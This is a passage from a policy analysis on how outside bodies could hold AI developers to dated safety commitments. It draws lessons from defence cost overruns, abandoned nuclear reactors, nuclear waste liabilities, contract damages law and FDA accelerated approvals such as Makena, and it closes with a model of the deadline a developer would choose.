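The last two rows apply Nunn-McCurdy's critical percentages to time, which the rule itself doesn't do. A fixed period of six months suits a spacecraft that takes a decade to build. But AI developers can release several models in six months, and xAI's safety framework, which was 102 days late, would not have met a six-month trigger.

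A percentage threshold alone is too sensitive for short tasks. Two weeks' work that runs four days late has slipped by 29%, and no outside body should spend time on that. A sensible trigger could require both a 25% slip and a delay of at least 30 days. Anthropic's Phase 1 would easily meet both conditions.

The trigger should also apply when a developer expects to be late, as NASA's does. Anthropic announced its new date in advance, so it would probably have met this requirement. Its wish to move staff to a broader security effort, now targeted for 1 July 2027, may also have been a good enough reason for reapproval. An outside reviewer could have asked how much sooner that effort would finish with the added staff, and what protection Anthropic would lack in the meantime. The reviewer would also need to keep both schedule figures, since after the change the company was on time by its current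 baseline but 138 days late by its original one.

### What an outside body for AI would need

The body would need a baseline that the developer can't change alone. The baseline would have to define the work as well as the date, because a company can meet almost any deadline by doing less. For Phase 1, it would have specified whether Anthropic could count the phase as complete without matching physical security. The body could approve a new date or a smaller project when circumstances changed, but it would keep the original terms on record.

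An AI reviewer would also need its own estimates. On Sentinel, the Air Force reported a 37% overrun, and a review from outside the service found 81%. The reviewer would need a legal right to see staffing, computing budgets and internal forecasts, because a company that is behind schedule has reason to withhold them. Even then, its estimates would be less reliable than the Pentagon's, because defence analysts can compare a new missile with decades of earlier ones, while hardly anyone has tried to secure an AI company against the world's best-funded attackers. It would therefore be more honest to give a range of likely dates than a single one.

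Finally, the body would need the power to stop work, but Congress's approach doesn't transfer directly. Cancelling a missile that overruns saves the public money, whereas cancelling a safeguard that overruns saves the developer money and leaves the public without protection. The body would therefore need to be able to stop the release or further training of the model that the safeguard was meant to make safe. Once the delay passed the trigger, a dated commitment would in effect become a condition of release. Congress can stop a missile by withholding funds, but an AI developer spends its investors' money, so the body would need a law to give it this power.

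Someone who doesn't want the product should make the decision. Sentinel survived largely because the Pentagon considered it essential to national security, and developers already argue that pausing would only help less careful rivals. The deciding body should also have milder options than a complete halt, such as limiting a model to certain customers or withholding permission for the next training run. If it can only stop a project entirely, it may certify nearly every late one, as the Pentagon has.

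An AI review body would probably have to decide within a few weeks, with the release on hold until it did. Missile programmes last for decades and can absorb a six-month review. But a developer that expects to earn $100 million a month from a new model would lose up to about $450 million if it had to wait 138 days for a late safeguard. A review as long as Sentinel's could cost it up to $565 million, and its customers would be waiting too.

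## Who paid when tankers, reactors and nuclear waste collection ran late

A reapproval rule such as Nunn-McCurdy determines whether a late project may continue, but who pays for the delay usually depends on a contract or law written years earlier, when everyone still expected the project to finish on time. In each of three large American projects, a different group paid.

| | KC-46 tanker | V.C. Summer reactors | Nuclear waste collection |
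|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Boeing | A South Carolina utility and its contractor, Westinghouse | The US Department of Energy |
| What they promised | 18 tankers by August 2017 | Two reactors by the end of 2020, after earlier delays | Collection from 31 January 1998 |
| What happened | The first tanker arrived in January 2019 | The owners gave up in 2017 | Collection has never begun |
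| Who paid most | Boeing | Electricity customers | Taxpayers |
| Could the payer have prevented the delay? | Mostly | No | Only by persuading Congress |

### Boeing's tanker

In February 2011 Boeing won a competition to build the KC-46, a version of its 767 airliner that refuels military aircraft in flight. The airliner and most of the refuelling technology already existed, so the Air Force thought the job carried little risk and chose a fixed-price contract. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019) describes the terms. The government would pay 60% of any overrun and Boeing 40% until the development price reached $4.9 billion, and Boeing would pay everything beyond that. Boeing also promised to correct defects at its own expense. It agreed to fixed or maximum prices for 175 production aircraft, which meant estimating its costs as far ahead as 2027.

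In 2014 Boeing found that it had designed the tanker's wiring wrongly. Contaminated fuel later corroded the tanks of a test aircraft, and Boeing and a supplier underestimated how much documentation the aviation regulator would want. The Air Force accepted its first tanker 35 months late. In January 2026 Boeing reported a further loss of $565 million. Everstine's *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* put the total overrun at $9.55 billion, Defense News (2026) put it at more than $8 billion, and Breaking Defense's *Boeing runs up fresh $565M loss on KC-46 tanker* (2026) put it at more than $7 billion. The three figures presumably cover different costs.

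Boeing could have prevented most of these problems, and paying for them gave it a reason to fix them. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told investors that the company had kept extra resources on the tanker so that it could deliver 19 on time in 2026. The finance chief said the factory was already redoing 20% less work than earlier in 2025. A fixed price should encourage this kind of improvement, but here it came almost 15 years into the contract.

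The Air Force still bore some of the cost. It planned to spend $57 million in one year to keep older tankers flying. It also agreed to pay more than $300 million to fix the boom, the rigid pipe that delivers fuel, because it was too stiff for lighter aircraft. Boeing did not have to pay for this because the Air Force had approved the specification.

The camera system that crews use to steer the boom worked poorly in some light. Boeing had agreed to redesign it at its own expense, but an April 2020 agreement allowed the cost of later design changes to fall on the government. Inside Defense reported that GAO concluded this effectively reversed the fixed-price terms.

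The Air Force had also given up some of its leverage. The contract tied progress payments to what Boeing spent, so by November 2015 the Air Force had made 80% of the progress payments it could make on the four test aircraft, although Boeing had completed only 15% of the flight test points. Later it accepted tankers with known defects and held back 20% of the price of each. Buyers find it hard to send back a late product they need, and the Air Force needed the tankers.

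### Whether the fixed price produced an honest bid

Four months after the award, the Air Force disclosed that Boeing had offered a ceiling price below its own cost forecast. It added that Boeing had broken no rules, because companies may bid below cost. The Washington Examiner's *Boeing projects about $300 million overrun on tanker contract* (2011) reported an expected overrun of up to $300 million, or about 6%.

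Boeing had a good commercial reason to underbid. An analyst quoted in IndustryWeek's *Boeing -- Not Taxpayers -- Will Pay for Cost Overruns* (2011) said it was willing to lose money on development to keep Airbus out of its home market. Jo Bonner, a congressman from Alabama, where the rival bidder had strong support, said that Boeing had "bought the tanker contract" (quoted in *Boeing projects $300M overrun on tankers* (2011)). Senator John McCain blamed the cost-sharing, which he said encourages contractors to "low-ball" their bids (quoted in HeraldNet's *McCain calls Boeing’s tanker cost overruns ‘unacceptable’*). Taxpayers would cover up to $600 million of the first $1 billion above the $3.9 billion target cost.

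So the fixed price did not produce an honest bid, but the deliberate underbid explains very little of the overrun. Even if Boeing foresaw the full $300 million, that is about 3% of the $9.55 billion overrun, which includes losses on production as well as development. Boeing knew it would lose some money but had no idea how much, which shows that making a company pay for underestimating its costs doesn't ensure that it can estimate them accurately.

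A contractor that has paid for delays under a fixed-price contract may avoid such contracts afterwards. In October 2023 Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, told investors that it had not signed any more fixed-price development contracts, "nor intend to" (quoted in Defense One (2023)). The following year Boeing planned to bid on a second round of drones that fly alongside fighters, unless it had to accept a fixed price, Defense News (2024) reported. When it won the F-47 fighter in 2025, the contract was cost-plus, meaning the government pays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Taxpayers therefore carry most of the risk of an overrun on the F-47.

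Although Boeing has refused some contracts of the same type as the tanker's, it accepted one to design and build two satellites (Schisgall, 2026, *Boeing Gets Air Force Satellite Pact for Up to $2 Billion*). Boeing seems to have become choosier about the risks it accepts, which is arguably what the Air Force should want from a bidder.

Boeing may also recover some of the tanker losses. In November 2026 the Pentagon bought the last 15 aircraft under the 2011 contract for $2.82 billion, or $188 million each (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force buys final KC-46 lot under Boeing's original tanker deal*). The Air Force plans to order up to 75 more, this time without a competition. Ortberg called the original deal "a bad contract" and said Boeing wanted to make money on the next one. To recover all $9.55 billion from 75 tankers, Boeing would have to add about $127 million to the price of each, a rise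 of 68%. It is very unlikely to get that much, but taxpayers will pay for whatever it does recover.

### South Carolina's abandoned reactors

Unlike Boeing, Westinghouse was not large enough to survive its mistake. It was building two reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, and electricity customers ended up paying much of the cost.

Customers had already been paying for years. In 2007 South Carolina passed the Base Load Review Act, which let a utility charge customers for the cost of financing a power station during construction. There was a reasonable argument for this, because paying the interest early reduces the total. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at 7% and takes ten years to build a plant. If it adds the interest to the debt, it owes $1.97 billion when the plant opens. If customers pay the interest of $70 million each year, they pay $700 million and the debt is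 still $1 billion, so the total is about $270 million lower. But customers pay that money before they get any electricity from the plant, and each year of delay costs them another $70 million. The law also let a utility recover what it had prudently spent on a plant it later abandoned.

South Carolina Electric & Gas, a subsidiary of SCANA, shared the project with state-owned Santee Cooper. The utility raised its rates nine times for the reactors, until those charges made up about 18% of a typical bill. It also hoped for up to $2.2 billion in federal tax credits, which required the reactors to be running by the end of 2020.

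In February 2016 Bechtel, an engineering company the owners had hired to review the project, concluded that the reactors would be finished well after the published dates. The owners did not give the review to the state's utility regulators. According to an indictment described in The Daily Muck's *Final Executive Sentenced in Proposed Nuclear Plant Disaster*, Jeffrey Benjamin, a senior Westinghouse executive, assured SCANA in August 2016 that the project would meet the tax-credit deadline. The public first saw the review in September 2017, when the governor released it.

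By then the project had ended. SCANA had used an option to fix the price of the remaining work, which should have left Westinghouse to pay for further overruns, as Boeing did. But Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and the owners abandoned the reactors on 31 July. According to SCETV, they had spent $9 billion on plants that never generated power. Nuclear News' *First prison sentence meted out in Summer failure* (2021) reported that the collapse cost customers and investors billions and put about 6,000 people out of work.

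Four executives were convicted. SCANA's chief executive, Kevin Marsh, admitted defrauding customers so that the company could win and keep its rate increases and qualify for the tax credits, S&P Global reported. He got two years in prison and a $5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct*. His colleague Stephen Byrne got 15 months. At Westinghouse, Benjamin got a year and a day, and Carl Churchman, who ran the construction site, got six months of home detention for lying to the FBI.

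Judge Mary Geiger Lewis sent Benjamin to prison partly to stop other executives from thinking they could settle such matters by writing a cheque, according to News From The States. The sentence deters lying about a delay but not the delay itself, since an executive who had told regulators the truth in 2016 would have committed no crime. But telling the truth would have put the rate increases and up to $2.2 billion of tax credits at risk, which is a strong reason to keep an unrealistic date.

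Customers got some of their money back through agreements made by Westinghouse and Dominion Energy, which bought SCANA in 2019. Together the agreements provide more than $4 billion of relief, according to the Justice Department. But regulators left the utility's customers to pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years, so some will still be paying in the late 2030s for reactors the owners abandoned in 2017.

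The customers could not have prevented any of this, because they could not switch to another utility or see the real schedule. *Ex-Westinghouse VP sentenced to jail in $9 billion nuclear heist*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, quotes a critic who blamed the legislators for letting the project go ahead at customers' expense. State regulators could have demanded an independent review before each rate increase, but they relied on the companies' account. Even SCANA may not have known everything. A prosecutor said at Marsh's sentencing that Westinghouse had known of the problem long before and had not told SCANA's executives (Insurance Journal's *Ex-SCANA CEO Sentenced to 2 Years in Nukegate*, 2021).

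### The nuclear waste that nobody collected

The owners of US nuclear plants have a much older claim. Under a 1982 law, they signed contracts with the Department of Energy to pay a fee on the electricity they generated. In return, the department agreed that by 31 January 1998 it would start taking away their spent fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. Customers paid the fees through their bills. One Wisconsin utility's customers had paid more than $215 million by 2009, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Wisconsin Electric v. USA* (2009). Exchange Monitor puts the national total at more than $40 billion by 2014, when the government stopped collecting the fee under a court order.

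Almost 29 years after the deadline, the department has not collected any fuel under these contracts. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site. Nevada fought the plan, the Obama administration moved to cancel it, and Congress stopped funding it. Courts rejected the department's argument that it owed nothing because the delay was unavoidable.

The courts treated the missed date as a partial breach. The contracts remain in force, so a utility claims the costs it has already incurred and claims again as new ones arise. The Congressional Research Service's *Contract Liability Arising from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act (NWPA) of 1982* counted about 78 claims by 2012. A utility can recover only what the delay cost it. If it spent $50 million on storage and would have spent $10 million even if the department had collected its fuel on time, it gets $40 million. The two sides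 argue at length about how much the utility would have spent anyway, because nobody knows exactly which plants' fuel the department would have collected first. The Wisconsin utility sued in 2000, won on liability in 2004 and was still in court over the amount in 2009.

The bill has grown faster than the government expected.

| Date | Paid so far | Forecast total if collection began by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
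| July 2009 | $565 million | More than $12 billion |
| 2012 | More than $2 billion | $20.8 billion |
| September 2018 | $7.4 billion | |

Cawley (2009), an official at the Congressional Budget Office, gave the 2009 figures in testimony to Congress. The 2018 total includes $5.3 billion in settlements and $2.1 billion in court judgments, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). In 2012 the Congressional Research Service expected each year of delay after 2020 to add about $500 million. By 2024 the payments had passed $10 billion, and the department expected to owe at least another $30 billion.

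The Treasury pays all of this from the Judgment Fund, a permanent account for legal claims against the government, rather than from the department's budget, and Congress does not have to vote on each payment. When the government settled an early case, an official predicted that the Treasury would recover the money from the department (Electricity Forum's *U.S. Settles Nuclear Case Over Burial of Waste*), but the Congressional Research Service's later account contradicts him. An energy secretary who spent an extra $300 million to start collection a year sooner would save taxpayers $500 million, but the secretary's own programmes would lose the $300 million and receive none of the savings.

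Charging the department's budget might not have solved the problem, because only Congress could change the site or restore the funding. Congress also has little reason to hurry. Hardly anyone notices another $500 million a year, which is about $1.50 per American, but a member of Congress who agrees to bury the waste at home can expect voters to notice.

The utilities recover roughly what they spent, because they had contracts with the US Department of Energy, kept records of their spending and could sue. They pledged to pass the damages on to their customers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. People who live near the stored fuel have no such contract, so they cannot claim damages under one.

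### Agreed damages for delay

The utilities spent years proving their losses. The Air Force had to work out what Boeing owed it for late tankers, and accepted compensation that included extra pilot training, GAO reported in 2018. Companies can avoid these arguments by agreeing in the contract on a sum for each day or week of delay. Such *liquidated damages* are common in construction.

Courts generally enforce a clause that sets the damages for late delivery if the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss, especially if the loss would be hard to prove. In a British case from 1904, a Scottish shipyard had agreed to pay Spain £500 a week for each warship it delivered late. The yard argued that Spain had lost nothing, because ships delivered on time would have been sunk with the rest of its fleet in the war of 1898. The judges made the yard pay. A country's loss from a missing warship can't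 be calculated, which is a good reason to agree on a sum beforehand.

Courts refuse to enforce agreed damages meant to punish. In 1947 the US Supreme Court heard the government's claim for agreed damages under a wartime contract for dried eggs. The supplier had missed the inspection date but had the eggs ready by the time the government asked for them. The Court rejected the claim because missing the inspection date could not have harmed the government.

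One justification for the rule is that contract law aims to put the injured side where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, and a penalty would leave that side better off than this. Another is that a buyer who stood to gain from a delay might try to cause one. Punishment is also normally the state's job, and the state has to follow procedures that a private company does not.

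Richard Posner, an American judge, made a respectable case against the rule in 1985, even as he followed it. He doubted that it made sense for large companies. He reasoned that a company that accepts a heavy penalty for lateness shows that it believes its own date, and a customer can use that information to choose between bidders. This information is missing when an AI developer announces a deadline. But Boeing accepted unlimited losses above its ceiling and was still badly wrong, so a company's confidence in its schedule is only moderate evidence that the schedule is right.

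### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer behind a release gate pays for its own delays, as Boeing did. Boeing's experience suggests that this will make a developer try harder to finish but may not make its first date realistic, particularly if an early date brings other benefits, such as investment or lighter regulation. A developer that suffers one expensive delay may also refuse to promise dates again. Boeing could refuse because the government was willing to offer cost-plus contracts, but a developer can't decline a legal duty in the same way.

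The tanker's fixed price also depended on stable requirements, and the Air Force made no major change to them between 2011 and 2018. AI developers are unlikely to have requirements that stable, since a safeguard designed against this year's attacks may need rebuilding when someone finds a new one. A regulator that enforced the original deadline anyway would sometimes get a safeguard that didn't protect against newer attacks.

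At V.C. Summer, regulators approved higher rates based on dates that the companies had reason to doubt, and the contractor apparently knew more about the schedule than the utility did. At an AI company, the engineers building a safeguard may likewise learn of a delay before the executives who announced the date. An outside reviewer who sees only the executives' forecasts could therefore miss the delay, and should question the engineers directly.

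A company could have its own equivalent of the Judgment Fund. If the legal budget covers a fine while the team that released a model without its safeguard keeps its bonuses, the people who caused the delay have about as little reason to hurry as the Energy Department does.

The biggest difference is that all three projects had buyers, while most AI safety work has none. The Air Force ordered tankers, the utility's customers paid for reactors, and the nuclear companies paid for waste collection. When Anthropic moved the first phase of its extreme-security study from May to September, no customer had a contract for the study or a loss to claim.

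Business customers could change this for safeguards that protect them. Suppose a hospital group would have to spend $40,000 a week on extra security staff until a developer's promised safeguard is ready. It could write that sum into its contract, and a court would probably enforce it. If 500 customers did the same, delay would cost the developer $20 million a week, or about $87 million a month, which is most of the $100 million a month that the developer in the opening example earns by releasing its model without the safeguard.

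This works only because the customers would suffer from the delay. If the safeguard instead stops criminals from using the model against other people, the hospital loses nothing when the safeguard is late. A clause charging $40,000 a week would then look like the government's claim over the eggs, and a court would probably refuse to enforce it. The people in danger have no contract to which they could add a better clause. Legislators can fill this gap with fines, because the rule against penalties restricts private contracts, not fines set by law. The European Union's fines, for example, do not require anyone to prove a loss.

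## Drug approvals granted before the evidence is complete

Patients have no contract that obliges a drug company to finish its tests on time, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can set a deadline on their behalf. Under a procedure called *accelerated approval*, in use for more than 30 years, the FDA lets a company sell a medicine on early evidence if the company agrees to complete the testing by a certain date. This is the closest parallel to releasing an AI model before its safety work is finished.

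### The bargain

A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, or that it improves a measure known to predict one of these benefits. During the AIDS crisis, patients were dying before trials could provide this evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore accepted weaker evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases with few other treatments. It can approve such a drug based on its effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether the benefit exists.

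The drug gets full approval if the trial succeeds, and the FDA can withdraw it if the trial fails. The company has to pass a release gate before it can start selling the drug, and to continue selling it, the company has to meet a commitment by its deadline.

### How often the trials ran late

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined whether companies were completing their confirmatory trials on time. It counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and almost twelve years late.

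The 35 overdue approvals, 13% of the total, understate how often confirmatory trials run late, because a trial that finished years late no longer counts as overdue. A later study reported by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, found that about half of the confirmatory trials it examined had missed their due dates.

Taxpayers covered much of the cost. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. The public paid this without knowing whether the drugs worked. Some presumably did, so the $18 billion is not a measure of waste. Private insurers and patients paid additional amounts.

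Patients also bore the medical risk. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that 17% of the Medicare patients who took a cancer drug with accelerated approval got one that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew.

Confirmatory trials run late partly because the drug is already on sale. Few patients will join a trial that might give them a placebo if their own doctor can prescribe the drug. Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, won accelerated approval in 2009 before its confirmatory trial had started, and recruiting became harder as doctors adopted it. The company had also not settled on the dose to test in combination with other drugs, and another manufacturer took over in 2019. The new trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

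A company that doubts its own drug also earns more by finishing its studies late. Drug makers acknowledged this incentive to Kaltenboeck and colleagues but said that the vast majority of companies act in good faith. Folotyn's delay could have been deliberate or in good faith, and this ambiguity is one reason regulators find it hard to punish delay.

### Makena

Makena is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The hormone dates from the 1950s, and pharmacies that mix medicines to order sold it for about $15 a dose. In 2003 a government-funded trial suggested that it worked, and a company sought approval to sell it as a branded drug.

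The trial had a serious weakness. Women on the placebo had an unusually high rate of premature birth, partly because more of them had already had two premature babies. In 2006, outside advisers to the FDA voted 19 to 2 that the trial had not shown fewer deaths or serious health problems among infants. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in February 2011, on condition that the maker run a second trial.

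| | Trial behind the approval | Confirmatory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2003 | 2019 |
| Women in the trial | 463 | 1,708 |
| What counted as an early birth | Before 37 weeks | Before 35 weeks |
| Early births with the drug | 37.1% | 11.0% |
| Early births with the placebo | 54.9% | 11.5% |

The difference in the second trial was small enough to be due to chance. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the maker asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA withdrew the drug on 6 April 2023, twelve years after approving it and three and a half years after the failed trial was published. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had formally forced a company to withdraw a drug approved on promising early data. Other makers had withdrawn their drugs themselves once they knew an order was coming.

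Covis Pharma, the last of Makena's owners, objected that the second trial included more white European women than Black Americans, who are at greater risk of premature birth. It wanted to keep selling the drug while it ran more studies. The objection had some basis, since the two groups of women clearly differed. But Makena's makers had been given eight years to produce the evidence, and the terms of the approval required them to show that the drug worked. Selling it in America had also presumably made American women harder to recruit.

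Makena's owners benefited financially from the delay. Los Angeles Times' *A drug for pregnant women doesn’t work, according to the FDA* (2022) reports that the first owner launched the drug at more than $1,400 a dose, then cut the price to $690 after an outcry. By 2022 the list price was $803 a dose, or about $13,000 for a typical course that would once have cost roughly $240. Covis said most buyers paid substantially less than the list price. Sales peaked at $387 million in 2017. At half that level, sales during the 30 months when the company contested the withdrawal would have totaled about $480 million.

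By early 2022, more than 310,000 women had taken the drug, whose possible side effects include blood clots and depression. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) estimates that Medicaid spent $362 million on Makena and its generic versions from 2019 to 2021, with about $252 million coming from the federal government and the rest from the states. Some of that spending came before the trial result, but the states had to keep buying Makena after they knew it had failed, because Medicaid generally has to cover any approved drug whose maker has signed a rebate agreement.

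### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, while the FDA was still deciding what to do about Makena. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act lets the agency require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also gave the FDA a quicker way to withdraw a drug when the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

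A company could claim that a trial was under way when it had done little more than write a plan. In its guidance, the FDA therefore asks companies to set a realistic completion date, show evidence of progress towards it and start enrolment.

The agency can make exceptions, and people who develop treatments for rare diseases want it to. Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn’t Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* reports their worry that companies would have to spend heavily on a trial before knowing whether the FDA accepts the surrogate measure. Small companies may also need revenue from the drug to pay for the trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a heart and muscle disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the US, had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling the voucher for faster FDA review it would receive with approval.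 The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025, and the company had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

### Whether trials now start and finish sooner

Confirmatory trials seem to be starting earlier. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory trial under way. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's head of cancer medicine, said nobody should be surprised that the agency had begun rejecting drugs because their trials were not far enough along.

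*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that cancer drugs took about 2.8 years to reach full approval if their confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Healio reported the findings in *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the drugs. The study also found that trials finished faster for drugs with larger benefits, and companies have more reason to start trials early when a drug is very promising.

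The evidence conflicts on whether cancer drugs are reaching full approval faster. One analysis cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that the average wait for full approval fell from 4.3 years in the period up to 2013 to 2.3 years afterward. The recent figure may be too low, because a drug approved in 2022 whose trial will take eight years isn't in the average yet. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, which covers approvals from 2013 to 2023, found that the wait had risen from 1.6 years to 3.6.

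Both studies found that failed drugs now leave the market sooner, after three or four years instead of nine or ten. The reform explains only part of this change, because the FDA began pressing companies to withdraw failed cancer drugs in 2021, before it had the new powers. Since the reform, only one company has fought a withdrawal to the end. The FDA removed the company's drug, Pepaxto, seven months after proposing to. Under the old rules, this took 30 months for Makena but only 11 months in another contested case.

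The FDA still sometimes gives a company more time. According to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), the agency refused full approval to Lumakras, a lung cancer drug with accelerated approval since 2021, but let it stay on sale and required a new trial by February 2028. This resembles the rebaselining of defence projects, except that the FDA sets the new date.

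Drug companies can also avoid the conditions of accelerated approval by getting regular approval instead. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated. In recent years, most of the approvals that relied on surrogate measures were regular ones, which carry no duty to run a confirmatory trial. The researchers call this the loss of a safety net. Stricter rules for accelerated approval give companies more reason to seek regular approval on the same evidence, although the FDA has to agree to it.

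### The case for early access

Accelerated approval brought patients some very good drugs years earlier, including early HIV treatments and Gleevec for leukaemia. Merck says its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* describes a model that estimates early access gave 911,000 American cancer patients an extra 263,000 years of life, with a range of 148,000 to 368,000. That averages three and a half months each, though a few patients will have gained years and many nothing. Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, promotes the result in *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, but even the low estimate is a large benefit.

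The case against early approval is that many of the drugs are never shown to benefit patients. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes* followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Only 20 were shown to improve survival or quality of life, but 29 received full approval, so at least nine received it without evidence of either benefit. Some of these may still help patients. In many trials, patients on the older treatment switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which makes any survival benefit harder to detect.

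Both supporters and critics of early approval have little reason to excuse a company for finishing its trial late. Suppose insurers spend $500 million a year on a new drug, and its three-year trial takes seven years. If the drug works, patients have been taking it all along and lose little from the delay. If it doesn't, insurers spend an extra $2 billion and patients have four more years of side effects with no benefit. The benefit of early access comes from the early approval, and delaying the trial doesn't add to it. The one good argument for leniency is that strict deadlines might stop small companies from developing drugs for rare diseases.

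### How far the parallel holds for AI

Like early drug approval, releasing an AI model before its safety tests are finished gives people something useful sooner, at the risk that the tests turn out badly. Starting those tests before release should help for much the same reason as in medicine. Once the model is on sale, finishing them brings the developer no new revenue, and its staff have a newer model to work on.

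The person who takes an unproven drug is seriously ill, has few alternatives and stands to gain if it works. The people most at risk from an AI model may never use it and so gain nothing from its early release. The postponed evidence also differs. The FDA mainly lets drug makers postpone proof of benefit and still requires evidence of safety at the start, although later trials sometimes reveal dangers that the first ones missed. AI developers postpone the evidence about risk, while their customers can judge a model's benefit for themselves within days.

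Drugs also stay on the market far longer than models do. Makena's owners had years of sales to lose if the FDA withdrew it. A developer whose model earns $100 million a month and will be replaced after a year would lose $200 million if the model failed its safety tests in month ten and had to be withdrawn. It would lose nothing if the tests didn't finish until month twelve. A threat to withdraw the model would therefore give the developer a reason to finish the tests late, unless the unfinished tests also delayed the next model.

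The FDA's greatest advantage is that it can refuse to approve a drug. Because a company can't sell the drug without approval, the FDA can insist that a confirmatory trial has begun first, whereas most AI releases need nobody's approval. The FDA does not always use this power well. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and found three that the agency had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of the three have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is running late. Still, the FDA's own reviewers worked for the government, while the people who review an AI developer's systems usually work for the developer.

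Whether a developer can fully withdraw an AI model depends on whether it has published the model's weights. A developer that runs an unpublished model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone in minutes, faster than any drug recall. When the FDA withdrew Makena, it acknowledged that some of the drug was already with distributors and clinics, but that stock would soon run out or expire. If the weights have been published, anyone who downloaded them can keep running and copying the model indefinitely, regardless of the late tests' results.

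## Which penalties make promised dates realistic

A regulator that wants realistic dates from AI developers has to know why the dates are wrong. One developer may sincerely expect to finish a safeguard in six months and take a year. Another may know the work will take a year but promise six months to please investors or the government. A fine for lateness gives the dishonest developer a reason to name a later date, but it has much less effect on the honest one, which doesn't expect to pay it.

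### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

Psychologists call the honest mistake the *planning fallacy*. People underestimate how long a task will take even when they know most similar tasks ran late. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment with psychology students who were writing a year-long thesis. Towards the end of the year, the students made "realistic" predictions of when they would finish. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished late. The students had nothing obvious to gain from predicting an early date, so this is fairly clean evidence of honest error.

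People make this mistake because they think through the steps of their own project and overlook how similar projects turned out. Once a plan exists, it becomes an *anchor*, a starting figure that people adjust too little. RAND studied 44 chemical plants that used new processes and found they cost more than twice the first estimates. Managers revised their estimates as work went on, but the estimates were still too low at every stage. Much AI safety work is also new, and its planners start from a date the company has already published.

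The Sydney Opera House is the standard example of deliberately understating a project's cost. The premier of New South Wales, Joe Cahill, publicised a budget of 7 million Australian dollars to get the building approved before an election. He told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop the project. It cost 102 million dollars and opened ten years late, and the architect got the blame.

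Outsiders often can't tell whether a wrong forecast was optimistic or deliberately misleading. Eurotunnel, which built the railway tunnel under the English Channel, told investors in 1987 that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the real cost was double the forecast. The company may have believed its figure, or it may have given it because it needed the money. The best test is to compare a company's public schedule with its private one. If its own engineers expect a later date than the one it announces, as at the V.C. Summer reactors, optimism doesn't explain the announced date.

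Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend different remedies for honest optimists and for people who understate on purpose. The optimists need better forecasts, based on what happened to other projects. The others already have better forecasts, so they need more scrutiny and a reason to publish them.

### A model of the date a developer will choose

A simple model shows how large a penalty has to be to provide that reason. Suppose a developer promises to finish a safeguard in *t* months. The work will actually take *T* months, which nobody knows yet. For each month later that it sets the date, the developer loses *g*, because investors, customers or officials are less impressed. For each month it is late, it pays *p*. It chooses the date that makes its expected cost as small as possible:

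*g·t + p·E[max(T − t, 0)]*

The expression after *p* is the average number of months late, counting an early finish as zero.

Setting the date a month later costs the developer *g* for certain. It saves *p* only if the work would still have been unfinished, so the average saving is *p* multiplied by the chance of being late. The developer should keep choosing a later date until the saving falls to the cost, which happens when

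*P(T is later than t) = g/p*

If each month of delay costs the developer five times what it gains by promising a date one month earlier, the developer will promise a date it has a one-in-five chance of missing.

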